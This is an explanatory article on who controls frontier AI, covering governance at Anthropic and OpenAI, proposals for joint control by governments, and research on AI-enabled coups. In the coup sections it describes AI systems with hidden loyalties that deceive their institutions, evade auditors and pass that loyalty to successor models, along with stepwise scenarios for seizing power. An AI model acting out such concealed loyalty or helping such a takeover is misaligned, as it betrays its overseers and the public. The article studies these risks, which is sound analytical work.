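# Joint democratic control of powerful AI, and the risk of leaving it to one government or one company

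## What would joint democratic control of powerful AI mean, and who controls it now?

Joint democratic control of powerful AI is a proposal to place the most capable AI under several elected governments acting together, or under bodies that answer to citizens. Supporters worry that whoever directs AI far more capable than people would no longer be constrained by courts, elections, rivals or the need for other people's cooperation. No such arrangement exists as of December 2026. The unelected leaders of a few frontier companies, the companies that build the most capable models of their day, decide most of what happens to those models.

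### The basic terms

Powerful AI, or transformative AI, is AI that could change the economy and the balance of power at least as much as industrialisation did. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a system that would outdo a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, use a computer as a remote employee does, and work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At the low end, a million copies working at ten times human speed would do ten million person-years of mental work in a year. Amodei grants that the physical world would slow some of this down, since experiments take time. In January 2026 he thought such AI could be one to two years away or considerably further.

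Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people, though authors use different thresholds. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

A trained AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model, which is why people worry about the weights being stolen. The model specification is the written statement of how a model should behave and whom it should obey. Anthropic calls its specification for its model Claude a constitution. Someone who has the weights can train the model further to follow a different specification, so in this respect the specification matters less than the weights.

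### What there is to decide

People arguing about "control of AI" often treat several decisions as one, even though different people could make each of them. One is whether to train a more capable model at all. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) argues that a legitimate democratic process would have to start with that decision. Lovely says companies ask people how they would adjust the technology but never whether it should exist.

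Another decision is whom the model obeys when its developer, its user and a government want different things. In a February 2026 podcast that Lovely quotes, Amodei suggested that representative governments might have input into Claude's constitution, but he immediately added that he would not do this today because legislatures are so slow.

Control also includes deciding who may use a model and for what. In early 2026 Anthropic would not give the United States government its AI without restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by labelling Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation that limits the business military contractors can do with the company, according to CBS News in *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Anthropic could set terms of use, but the government could restrict its business in response.

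The last decision is when to release a model. A company can run a model in-house before any customer sees it, and an overseer who can only block releases cannot control that use. This gap is serious when the concern is concentrated power, because the people best placed to misuse an unreleased model are the ones who already have it.

### Four meanings of "democratic"

People call at least four different arrangements democratic.

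- **Control by one elected government.** The United States, for example, could take over its frontier companies or direct them. American voters could remove that government. Nobody else could.
- **Control by several elected governments.** Each government answers to its own voters, and each also needs the agreement of others before it can act.
- **Direct decision by citizens.** People vote on what the AI should do, or a citizens' assembly decides for them. Such an assembly is a body of people chosen by lot to mirror a population, who hear evidence before they decide or recommend.
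- **Wide access.** Many people have capable AI of their own to use. This is what technology companies usually have in mind when they talk of "democratising" AI.

"Joint democratic control" refers to control by several elected governments, in some versions with a citizens' body attached.

Wide access differs from joint control, because a person can have access to an AI without having any control over it. *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (Michael Dickens, 2026) uses "democratising" only for wide access to artificial superintelligence (ASI). It separates this from a single dominant AI under a democratic government and from a single dominant AI whose actions people vote on. Dickens wants to protect individual liberty, and prefers wide access to the voting version because majority rule over one all-powerful system could force everyone to live as the majority wants.

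But Dickens points out that everyone will get access to superintelligence only if whoever builds it first chooses to share it, and they may decide not to. If people still have civil liberties after superintelligence arrives, Dickens writes, it will only be because its controllers allow them. Dickens sketches a plan of gradual wide access to get around this, but would prefer that countries agree to pause frontier development altogether.

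An ordinary subscription shows the same split between access and control. Someone who pays for Claude can use it, but as the newsletter Popular AI (2026) observed in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, neither a subscription nor a block of shares would change who makes decisions about the model. Conversely, five governments could share control of a model that no member of the public may use. A proposal for joint control therefore still needs to specify who gets access, and the fact that a company has millions of users does not show who controls its model.

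### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. On 26 October 2026, it filed to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls the company's governance structure "novel". The company has five classes of stock, mostly to separate ownership from control.

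| Class | Holder | Vote | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | Together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | One share, held by a company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
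| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of up to five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, its first description of the trust, Anthropic planned for the trust's share of board seats to grow to a majority. In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors now made up most of the board. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), citing the final prospectus, reports that after the share sale the trust elects four of seven directors and the general shareholder vote elects three. The founders' share alone carries a majority of that general vote, so the founders fill those three seats.

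*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees in office when Anthropic filed: Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The trustees and the seven founders, eleven people in all, choose the entire board. The trustees also choose their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit.

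Public investors paid about $93.5 billion for 1.127 billion Class A shares, at $83 each, in the offering that closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). According to the filing, which Lichtenberg quotes, holders of these shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Issuing more stock does not dilute the founders' 50.1%. Their share loses its power only once fewer than three of the seven remain in the holding company for 90 days. But if a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders. Amazon owned 14.6% of the company after the sale and Google 13.4%, by Zinner's account, but they have even less say in a general vote because both hold voteless Class N stock. Suppliers like Google do have contractual rights over financing.

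The trust has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, as Popular AI notes from the filing, so it influences the company through the directors it chooses and the advice it gives. It can also lose its board majority when a seat is empty. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October 2026, which left three directors on each side, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties.

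Other people may be able to remove the trust altogether. The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, describe a "kill switch" that lets a supermajority of investors (a required share of votes above one half) remove the trustees. They see an earlier experiment with mission guardians as a reason for the switch, because in their judgement it hurt investors and achieved the opposite of its mission. loops found no such switch in the company's charter as it stood in October, and presumed that it is in the trust agreement, which is not public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust can restrain the founders only as long as the employees do not side with them against it. That may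 still be a valuable check, but it depends on the staff, and the public has no part in it.

### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. On 28 October 2025 the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every member of the Group's board and can replace directors at any time. It can do this without a majority of the shares because it holds special voting rights. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26% of the Group, Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and current and former employees and investors held the other 47%.

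The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee governs safety and security practices across the organisation. Not For Private Gain, a group of advocates who assessed the restructuring, reported that the nonprofit's approval rights over safety and security decisions include the power to halt a model's release. They also saw a weakness in the nonprofit's control of the Group's directors, since only the nonprofit can hire them but others can also fire them.

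Arguably, a bigger weakness is that the overseers and the overseen are largely the same people. Seven of the eight Foundation directors named at the restructuring, including chief executive Sam Altman, also took seats on the Group's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee and is only an observer at the Group. OpenAI promised to move a second director to observer status within a year. The Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who works for the US government's AI standards centre, to its board and safety committee, with observer status at the Group. It also added two business executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards.

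The attorneys general of California and Delaware, both elected, spent about a year reviewing OpenAI's restructuring, and OpenAI made governance commitments in connection with their reviews. This gave the two states some leverage over how the company organises itself, but no say in what it trains or whose instructions its models follow. At the federal level, the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary.

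### Where the call for shared control came from

Some of the earliest prominent calls for shared control came from the companies themselves. In May 2023, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They wanted the leading developers to coordinate. They suggested that major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or that everyone could agree to cap how fast the most capable AI improves each year.

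They also expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. An international authority would oversee any effort above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Smaller projects would be exempt, and individual countries would still decide questions such as what an AI may say.

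The three were ambitious and vague about democracy. They wrote that people around the world "should democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI ...", and that individual users should have a lot of control within those bounds. Their statement combines a joint government project, direct decision by citizens and personal control for users, but they did not say which would prevail in a conflict. They admitted that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for the public to decide. The structure OpenAI adopted two and a half years later gives neither governments nor the public a seat on either board.

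Later that year, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist outside the companies, called for a multilateral network of laboratories to research safe and defensive AI in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023).

When a television interviewer asked Amodei, who runs one of these companies, in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman, he replied "No one. Honestly, no one", and said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions (Fortune, 2025). In September 2026 another interviewer asked whether he would give the technology up to the government. Amodei first said he would give it up to "the right combination of governments". He then said he did not know about handing it over, but that some kind of oversight or joint governance by democratically elected governments might be the direction to go in, and that it would take years. Lovely, who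 reprints the exchange, doubts that Amodei would accept a fully subordinate position under any government or group of governments, and Amodei's retreat in mid-answer gives that doubt some support. Amodei was firmer in opposing control by one government, which he said "could abuse this technology just as easily as a single company could".

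## How could control of AI let a company or a government seize power?

People who seize power illegitimately have always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and citizens to comply. When enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's specification for its Claude models, warns that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might have refused. It therefore tells Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab requires, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. But whoever holds the weights could train the model to stop refusing.

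### Why a coup needs cooperation

Tom Davidson, of the AI strategy organisation Forethought, described two kinds of coup in an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In a military coup, officers use troops to take over abruptly. In an executive coup, a leader already in office gradually removes the checks on their power, for example by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020.

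A military coup often doesn't need the support of most of the army. Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side, so the plotters' main task is to convince each unit that the others have already joined them. This is why they capture radio stations. Some plotters call the senior officers together, announce that everyone in the room supports the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. A tenth of the army can win this way if every other unit believes it would be resisting alone.

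Refusing to join a coup protects a country best when people expect others to refuse too. Davidson thinks American soldiers do expect this of each other, which makes a coup very hard to stage in the United States. More than 200 coups succeeded worldwide between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), but mature democracies rarely saw even an attempt. Refusal can also work after a coup. Davidson told AXRP that one military government in Ghana became so unpopular across society that it handed power back, because it could not run the country without everyone else's cooperation.

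### What changes when AI can do the work

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and can control robots good enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. This was far beyond any AI that existed at the time.

Forethought researchers estimate that one AI company could run 1 to 10 billion AI workers by 2030 if each needs about as much computation as a human brain. Because each would work around the clock, about five times a person's hours, together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. If each needed a hundred times as much computation, that total would fall to between 50 and 500 million, which is still plenty to staff a government. Physical work is further off. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot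 costs $18 an hour to run, which mass production could push below $1, but robots would need to improve greatly before they could do everything a person can.

A ruler with an AI workforce could withstand a general strike. The ruler could also do without the allies who helped in the coup, which no dictator has managed before. The report also describes a slower effect, by analogy with countries that depend on oil revenue. A government that gets its money from a few AI companies instead of taxpayers has less reason to care whether its citizens prosper, and those citizens have less bargaining power.

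### Loyal AI, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Forethought's report identifies three things that would make a coup more likely. One is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader, meaning that the AI carries out that person's instructions even when they conflict with the law or the institution's purpose. The researchers don't expect this by default, but they describe how decisions that look reasonable at the time could lead to it. In a company, managers might train an AI engineer to follow any legal instruction, and reject further ethical limits because these would slow the work down. In an army, designers might train robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority.

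It is hard to settle whether an order is legal in a constitutional crisis, because the authorities disagree about the law and an AI may not know enough of the facts to judge. Today's military AI follows instructions, and a human operator is responsible for whether they are lawful. If designers apply the same rule to a robot that replaces a soldier, they remove the person who would have refused an unlawful order. Tom Davidson told the AXRP podcast that a robot army obeying only the president would clearly violate the intention of the US Constitution, but that he could not be confident the text forbids it.

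Davidson thinks the loyalty of 10% of the army would be enough to seize power if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Programming military robots to do nothing when in doubt could therefore help someone seize power, even though it sounds cautious.

The report's second concern is hidden loyalty, in which an AI appears to serve its institution while working for someone else. The Forethought researchers think the head of a leading AI company is the person most likely to arrange this. AI systems inside the company would help to build their successors, so a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next and eventually reach systems that the government buys. In 2025, creating a hidden loyalty would have taken a lot of technical work by people who would probably have noticed what they were doing, and testers could have found it easily. If AI takes over the research,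 few people may be left to notice. Outside auditors might also miss the problem because their AI is weaker than the company's. But detection methods will improve too, and it is unclear whether detection or concealment will advance more.

Davidson himself sees large obstacles. Someone could keep a copy of the model and discover the loyalty years later with a new test. The company's general-purpose AI probably wouldn't control drones directly, but would help design hundreds of specialised systems. The hidden loyalty would have to carry over into enough of those systems without being caught by military reviewers, who are already looking for foreign spies.

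Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested another deterrent. A company head who learns that an AI can hide its loyalties should wonder whether it is hiding something from them too, and even a 1 in 20 chance of handing the world to an AI with its own goals ought to worry someone who already has a comfortable life. Davidson was not convinced, because the company could keep some tests the AI hadn't been taught to pass, and an executive already willing to sell the model widely would have accepted much of this risk anyway. He agreed that an executive who took the risk seriously would hesitate to rush the AI into the military, as a plotter would need to do.

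Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to AI much stronger than everyone else's. The number of leading developers could shrink as costs rise, and the report cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. A government might also merge the developers into one project for security reasons. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, and they may never release the ones that are best at designing weapons. Access could also narrow within a company. Many researchers now need the newest model to do their jobs, but once AI does those jobs, perhaps only the top executives will have access, and they could demand to use the model without monitoring.

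The advantage of exclusive access depends on how good AI becomes at politics, which is harder to predict than its skill at programming. Studies that put AI near the top of the human range in persuasiveness surprised Davidson. But he expected strategic planning to come later than coding and mathematics, because a computer can automatically check a proof or a program but not a political plan.

These dangers also reinforce each other. An executive whose AI researchers obey without question can order them to build a hidden loyalty into the AI they develop. A president with the best AI adviser in the country can ask it how to get loyal systems into the army. An AI with a hidden loyalty could give its secret master good advice and everyone else bad advice.

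### Five routes to a coup

The Forethought researchers describe four routes that use military AI, along with the older kinds of coup that AI would make easier.

| Route | What it requires | Who could try it |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | The armed forces use autonomous weapons that put one person's orders first | A head of state or senior officer |
| Hidden loyalty | The armed forces use AI that secretly serves someone outside the chain of command | Most likely the head of an AI company |
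| Hacking | The armed forces use autonomous weapons, and one group has far better hacking AI than the defenders | Officials or executives with exclusive access |
| Rapid, secret build-up | One group has AI that can design and manufacture weapons without human workers | A company head, a head of state or a senior officer |
| Conventional coup or gradual takeover | A leader has loyal AI in the civil service, or much better AI for strategy and persuasion than opponents have | A head of state or senior officers |

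Only the build-up and the conventional route would work against a country whose army still consists of people. The researchers point out that if one company's AI had designed most of an army's weapons in a hurry, many of them would probably share the same flaws, which makes hacking the entire army at once more plausible than it sounds.

Here is how the build-up might go for the head of a company, adapted from one of the report's scenarios.

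1. The company's AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up. The chief executive replaces the staff with AI systems that follow the chief executive's instructions.
2. These systems invent years' worth of technology in months. The company takes in trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots.
3. The government starts to worry about monopoly and tries to break the company up.
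4. The chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, uses them against key military and government officials, and declares a new government while more drones patrol the capital.

The last good time to stop the company is step 2, when the government still has all the armed force and the company still needs land, electricity and permits. By step 3 the company owns factories that can switch to making weapons, and by step 4 it has no employees whose refusal would matter. Inspectors would have to check what a factory could make at short notice, as well as what its owner intends to make.

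In the route the report calls secret, only the switch to making weapons has to be hidden. A company with trillions of dollars and many robot factories would be one of the most conspicuous organisations on Earth. The scenario therefore requires a government to see the factories being built and think they are only an economic boom, or perhaps a monopoly. That could happen, since governments like investment, but the government would have missed the threat while it still had the power to act.

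The flawed command structure gives a head of government a simpler plan, which Davidson outlined to AXRP.

1. During a confrontation with a rival power, the military rushes to replace soldiers with AI-controlled robots.
2. The president says that the robots should obey the commander-in-chief. Critics object that this would make a coup easy, but the president has enough supporters to push it through.
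3. The president starts to ignore the courts and the legislature. When people protest, the robots clear the streets.
4. The president dismisses or jails officials who refuse orders, and replaces them with AI.

Again, opponents have to act at step 2, when legislators can still refuse the money, officers and engineers can object, and a court can hear a challenge. If opponents insist that several commanders must approve large operations, the president alone cannot move enough robots to take over. After step 3, a court can still rule against the president, but nobody can enforce the ruling. The plan doesn't need a brilliant AI strategist because, as Davidson remarks, the strategy is obvious. He also expects little bloodshed, because a president benefits from still looking legitimate.

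The president in this example does everything in public and claims a legal right to do it. A company head who wants the army's AI to be loyal to them has to hide this, and a single discovery could end the plan. Davidson gives this as a reason to think the presidential route may be more likely, though company heads have the advantage of already controlling the AI.

When Filan asked how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson said 10%, and called the number "very made up". To reach it, he imagined two doubtful steps, each with a probability of about 40%, which multiply to 16%, roughly the right range. He then noticed that there are two routes, one through a company and one through the president, and that perhaps he should add their probabilities. Two independent routes at 16% each would give about 29%. Because the estimate could nearly triple within one answer, it is mostly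 evidence that Davidson takes the risk seriously. He thought the danger was greater in countries such as China and Russia, whose rulers have already removed most checks on their power.

### From the first AGI project to a world government

All of these routes end with control of one country. If that country leads the world in AI, the new ruler might then dominate the others. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short work-in-progress note, Hadshar and William MacAskill argue that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anyone staging a coup.

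The obvious arrangement for an AGI project is to give its governing board the right to change the model specification and the final say on what it means where it is unclear. If the project can also make the AGI follow the specification reliably, the board controls the behaviour of that AGI and of the systems it builds.

The next step is an intelligence explosion, in which AI capability rises rapidly because AI does the research that improves AI. The AGI helps to build superintelligence while everyone else is still catching up. The project then has a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else unless they quickly check its power. Hadshar and MacAskill suggest that it might be able to automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. They call this speculative.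 The project alone would decide whether to share its power, for instance by publishing the AI's weights.

A board that was only trying to run a company or a research programme could therefore end up in charge of the world, without anyone breaking a law or planning anything sinister. That makes the argument more unsettling than the coup scenarios, but it also needs stronger assumptions about AI progress. Hadshar and MacAskill name three, about its speed, length and concentration.

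Speed can turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose the leading project is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and AI then makes its research ten times faster. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has made thirty months' worth of progress at the old pace. But rapid progress also has to last. If it hits a ceiling soon afterwards, the rival reaches the same ceiling three months later, and the lead is gone unless the leader has already used it. The leader also has to be able to do most of the work alone, which is what concentration means here. If its next step depends on chips from a factory in another country, the factory's owners can refuse to sell.

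Hadshar and MacAskill think an intelligence explosion is fairly likely, but they say nobody knows how fast, long or concentrated it would be. They claim that current evidence cannot rule out an explosion that is extreme in all three respects. This seems right, and it is a good reason to plan for the possibility. But it doesn't make a world government the expected outcome, and they acknowledge that bottlenecks might slow progress, competitors might catch up and governments might adapt to AGI without much difficulty.

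The argument also assumes that people can get AGI to do what they intend. Forethought's coup report does not rely on this assumption, because a plotter could believe that an AI was loyal, use it to take power, and then lose that power to the AI.

### A company against a state

Companies have toppled governments, but Davidson told AXRP that this was rare and mostly involved rich American firms, such as the fruit company behind the phrase "banana republic", acting in very poor countries. He knew of no case in which an arms manufacturer used its own weapons to take over its own country. Arms makers need soldiers to operate their weapons, and an army buys from several manufacturers. A company that made autonomous weapons would not need soldiers, and if one company's AI designed most of the weapons, the army would no longer have several independent suppliers.

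Anthropic's Amodei ranks AI companies just below authoritarian governments as a risk. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he points out that these companies control large data centres, know best how to use their models and have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could try to brainwash.

*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) explains how a company might overtake a state. Cotra argues that just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars, people will increasingly need AI to protect them from hacking, fraud, propaganda and drone attacks carried out with AI. This is tolerable while several companies offer AI of about the same quality. As of June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of each other for about two years. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become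 an enormous gap in capability. The army and the police would then depend on the leading company for protection against that company's own AI.

From there, Cotra sees two ways for the company to gain power over the state. It could train its AI to be loyal to the company or its chief executive and then sell it to the government, which would in effect make the AI a double agent inside the government. Or it could keep its best AI to itself and develop weapons that threaten the US military. Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train models to obey the law instead of the company, with a third party checking both. Keeping several companies evenly matched would also help, but a close race leaves each less time to make its AI safe.

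In their Forethought note, Hadshar and MacAskill expect a state to prevail over a private company that builds AGI. They think a company is the least likely of the possible builders they consider to become a world government, because its own government starts with far more armed force, can monitor what the company is doing, and can take it over or threaten to. In a comment on Cotra's essay, a reader named Linch similarly predicts that partial or full nationalisation is much more likely. The executive branch would then have a great deal of control over what the models are trained to do and when they are released.

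Which of them is right depends largely on timing. Early on, the state is more powerful than the company. The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label for Anthropic was a mild use of that power, and a government that felt threatened could go much further. But the government has to know what the company has built before it can step in, and the best evidence may be inside the company. It also has to act before it depends on the company's AI for its own defence. Soldiers who seize a data centre would get the model's weights, but if the model obeys only the chief executive, the government would still have to retrain it, possibly with no trustworthy AI to help. Cotra's scenario is plausible if the decisive change happens within months and mostly out of sight. If it takes years, it is hard to see why a government would let a company get that far.

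But a takeover by the state would leave a head of government with both the army and the strongest AI in the country, more than either the president or the chief executive had at the start of the examples above. Nobody else in the country could then take the AI away from the government. Hadshar and MacAskill note that other countries could still press for a copy of the weights by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips.

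### If change is slow and rivals stay close

Many researchers doubt that any project will pull so far ahead. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, and argued that its large economic and social effects would take decades, because new methods have to become products, and people and organisations then have to change how they work to use them. They rejected the idea of a sudden leap to superintelligence, and expected people and organisations to remain in control.

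By November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan, now writing with Rishi Bommasani, gave more weight to rapid progress than they had before. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has its effects. New drugs, for example, would have to go through years of clinical trials, however quickly AI discovered them. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would make it hard for one company or government to keep exclusive access.

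Kapoor and colleagues are testing the idea that AI could improve itself. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and on tasks whose answers are easy to check, where it has improved rapidly. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. The team plans to repeat the tests with better models. The result is evidence that AI cannot yet run a research programme alone, but it is weaker evidence against a large speed-up in AI research, because much of that work is writing code and running experiments whose results are easy to measure.

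Others doubt that AI could replace the officials. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi deny that AGI offers the prospect of a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, a ruler would still need civil servants, who could refuse orders.

If the sceptics are right, the world-government argument is much weaker, because it depends on progress being fast, lasting and concentrated in one project. Cotra's scenario would also be less plausible. The usual delays may not slow a company's research much, because it can reorganise itself around its own AI faster than a hospital or a ministry can. But it cannot threaten an army until it has built something physical, which requires factories and suppliers and gives the government time to notice.

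The scenario of the president with the robot army is less affected, because it doesn't require an intelligence explosion or a lead over anyone. It would work just as well if ten companies sold equally good AI, provided the army gave all of it the same orders. Slow adoption would delay the danger and give legislators longer to write the rules, but the danger could begin before the whole army was automated. Forethought's coup report points out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening, so a country with mostly human soldiers could still be at risk from the units it automated first.

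## Can one elected government be trusted with it?

The president with the robot army won an election, so elections alone don't guarantee that AI won't be abused. But an elected government has a better claim to control powerful AI than a company does. Voters can remove it, judges can order it to stop, and it has the police and soldiers to make a company obey. It also exists already, whereas several governments would first have to agree on how to share control. It is less clear whether voters, courts and the legislature could still restrain the government once it had the AI.

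### The case for public ownership

In August 2026, Schneier and Sanders, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, proposed turning the two companies into US government agencies that produce AI as a public good, but only if investors gave up on them. They thought this could happen because models are expensive to train and lose their value within months. Anthropic's very large share sale in November suggests that investors have not given up yet. Most of the argument would also apply to a profitable company, though the government would have to pay far more to buy one.

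Schneier and Sanders think Congress could oversee a public AI lab more rigorously than venture capitalists oversee a private one. The lab could publish its models, refuse advertising and train only on licensed data. It could also base its training budget on what the public would gain rather than on outdoing a competitor. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs.

They would split each company in two. The researchers would work in something like a national laboratory, and the data centres would operate like water or electricity utilities, with local or regional owners. Their reasons are economic, but the split would also make AI harder to misuse. A president who wanted to run millions of copies of a model for a private purpose would need computers that belonged to other public bodies, some of which might refuse.

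The proposal doesn't explain how a president might abuse a public lab. Schneier and Sanders regard AGI as a fanciful goal, so they have little reason to worry about an AI workforce that could replace soldiers and officials. If they are wrong about AGI, the danger from a president would remain. Congress would control the agency's budget, but the president would normally direct its work. Clive Robinson, a commenter on Schneier's blog, predicted that the current administration would use such agencies for "authoritarian control".

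### The case against government control

In June 2026, Adam Thierer of the think tank R Street opposed every form of nationalisation, including what he calls "soft" nationalisation, in which the government takes shares in AI companies or a portion of their profits. Senator Bernie Sanders had suggested a 50% public stake in large AI companies, and Trump administration officials had reportedly held early talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares.

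Thierer first argues that officials would have to choose which companies and technical methods to support, and that companies would then compete for political favour instead of customers. He draws on the economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter put in charge of the board that regulated American airline routes and fares. Kahn concluded that the board protected the airlines so thoroughly that the only remedy was to abolish it.

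This argument is weaker for frontier AI than for most industries. Thierer contrasts government control with thousands of entrepreneurs trying out ideas, but only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models. And people who think AI is advancing too quickly may not mind if a public agency slows it down.

Thierer is more persuasive about political pressure. The administration took stakes or special "golden shares" in a dozen companies in about a year, and used its rights in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. The same power over an AI company could let officials influence its models' answers about the government. Thierer also describes how Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and remarks by late-night hosts.

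But the government doesn't own those broadcasters. Carr could threaten them because they need licences, and AI companies likewise need permits, contracts and export approvals. Keeping AI companies private therefore doesn't stop politicians from pressuring them, although it does leave owners with an interest in resisting and the money to go to court.

### Which abuses could an election correct?

Voters can correct an abuse if they find out about it in time and the government still has to leave office when it loses an election. These conditions would hold much better for some abuses of AI than for others.

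Favouritism in regulation is probably the easiest to reverse. Suppose a government delays a critic's new model for six months with safety tests while a friendly company's model passes in a week. The critic will complain loudly, and a new government can appoint different regulators. But it can't give the critic its six months back. If AI research is speeding up at the time, that delay could decide which company leads the industry.

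Mass analysis of citizens' data is harder to correct because people may never learn about it. American agencies can buy personal data that companies have collected, and an AI could combine a person's movements, purchases and messages to infer their politics or health. A government could find a journalist's source this way, or identify the organisers of a protest before it takes place. It could also use the results to win the next election. Even if it lost, its successor would inherit the data and the system, and might keep using them.

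If a president uses armed robots to stay in power, an election cannot correct it. Voters would have to remove the president after the government bought the robots but before the president used them against the public.

An elected government might also use AI to dominate other countries, and even a perfectly working election might not prevent this. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares a country with powerful AI facing one only three years behind to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. A government with that advantage could dictate trade terms or borders to people who cannot vote it out, while its own voters might benefit.

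### What the Pentagon and Anthropic each demanded

A 2026 dispute tested how far an American company can refuse its own government. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense. The terms allowed the military to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

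The fullest public account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which draws on both sides' emails and sworn statements. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. Amodei explained that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision. He also thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. If he was right about the law, "all lawful uses" would include surveillance that Congress had never considered.

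The government also had a serious argument. Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, recalled that at a December 2025 meeting the company's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception. No commander would want to call a supplier in the middle of an operation. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

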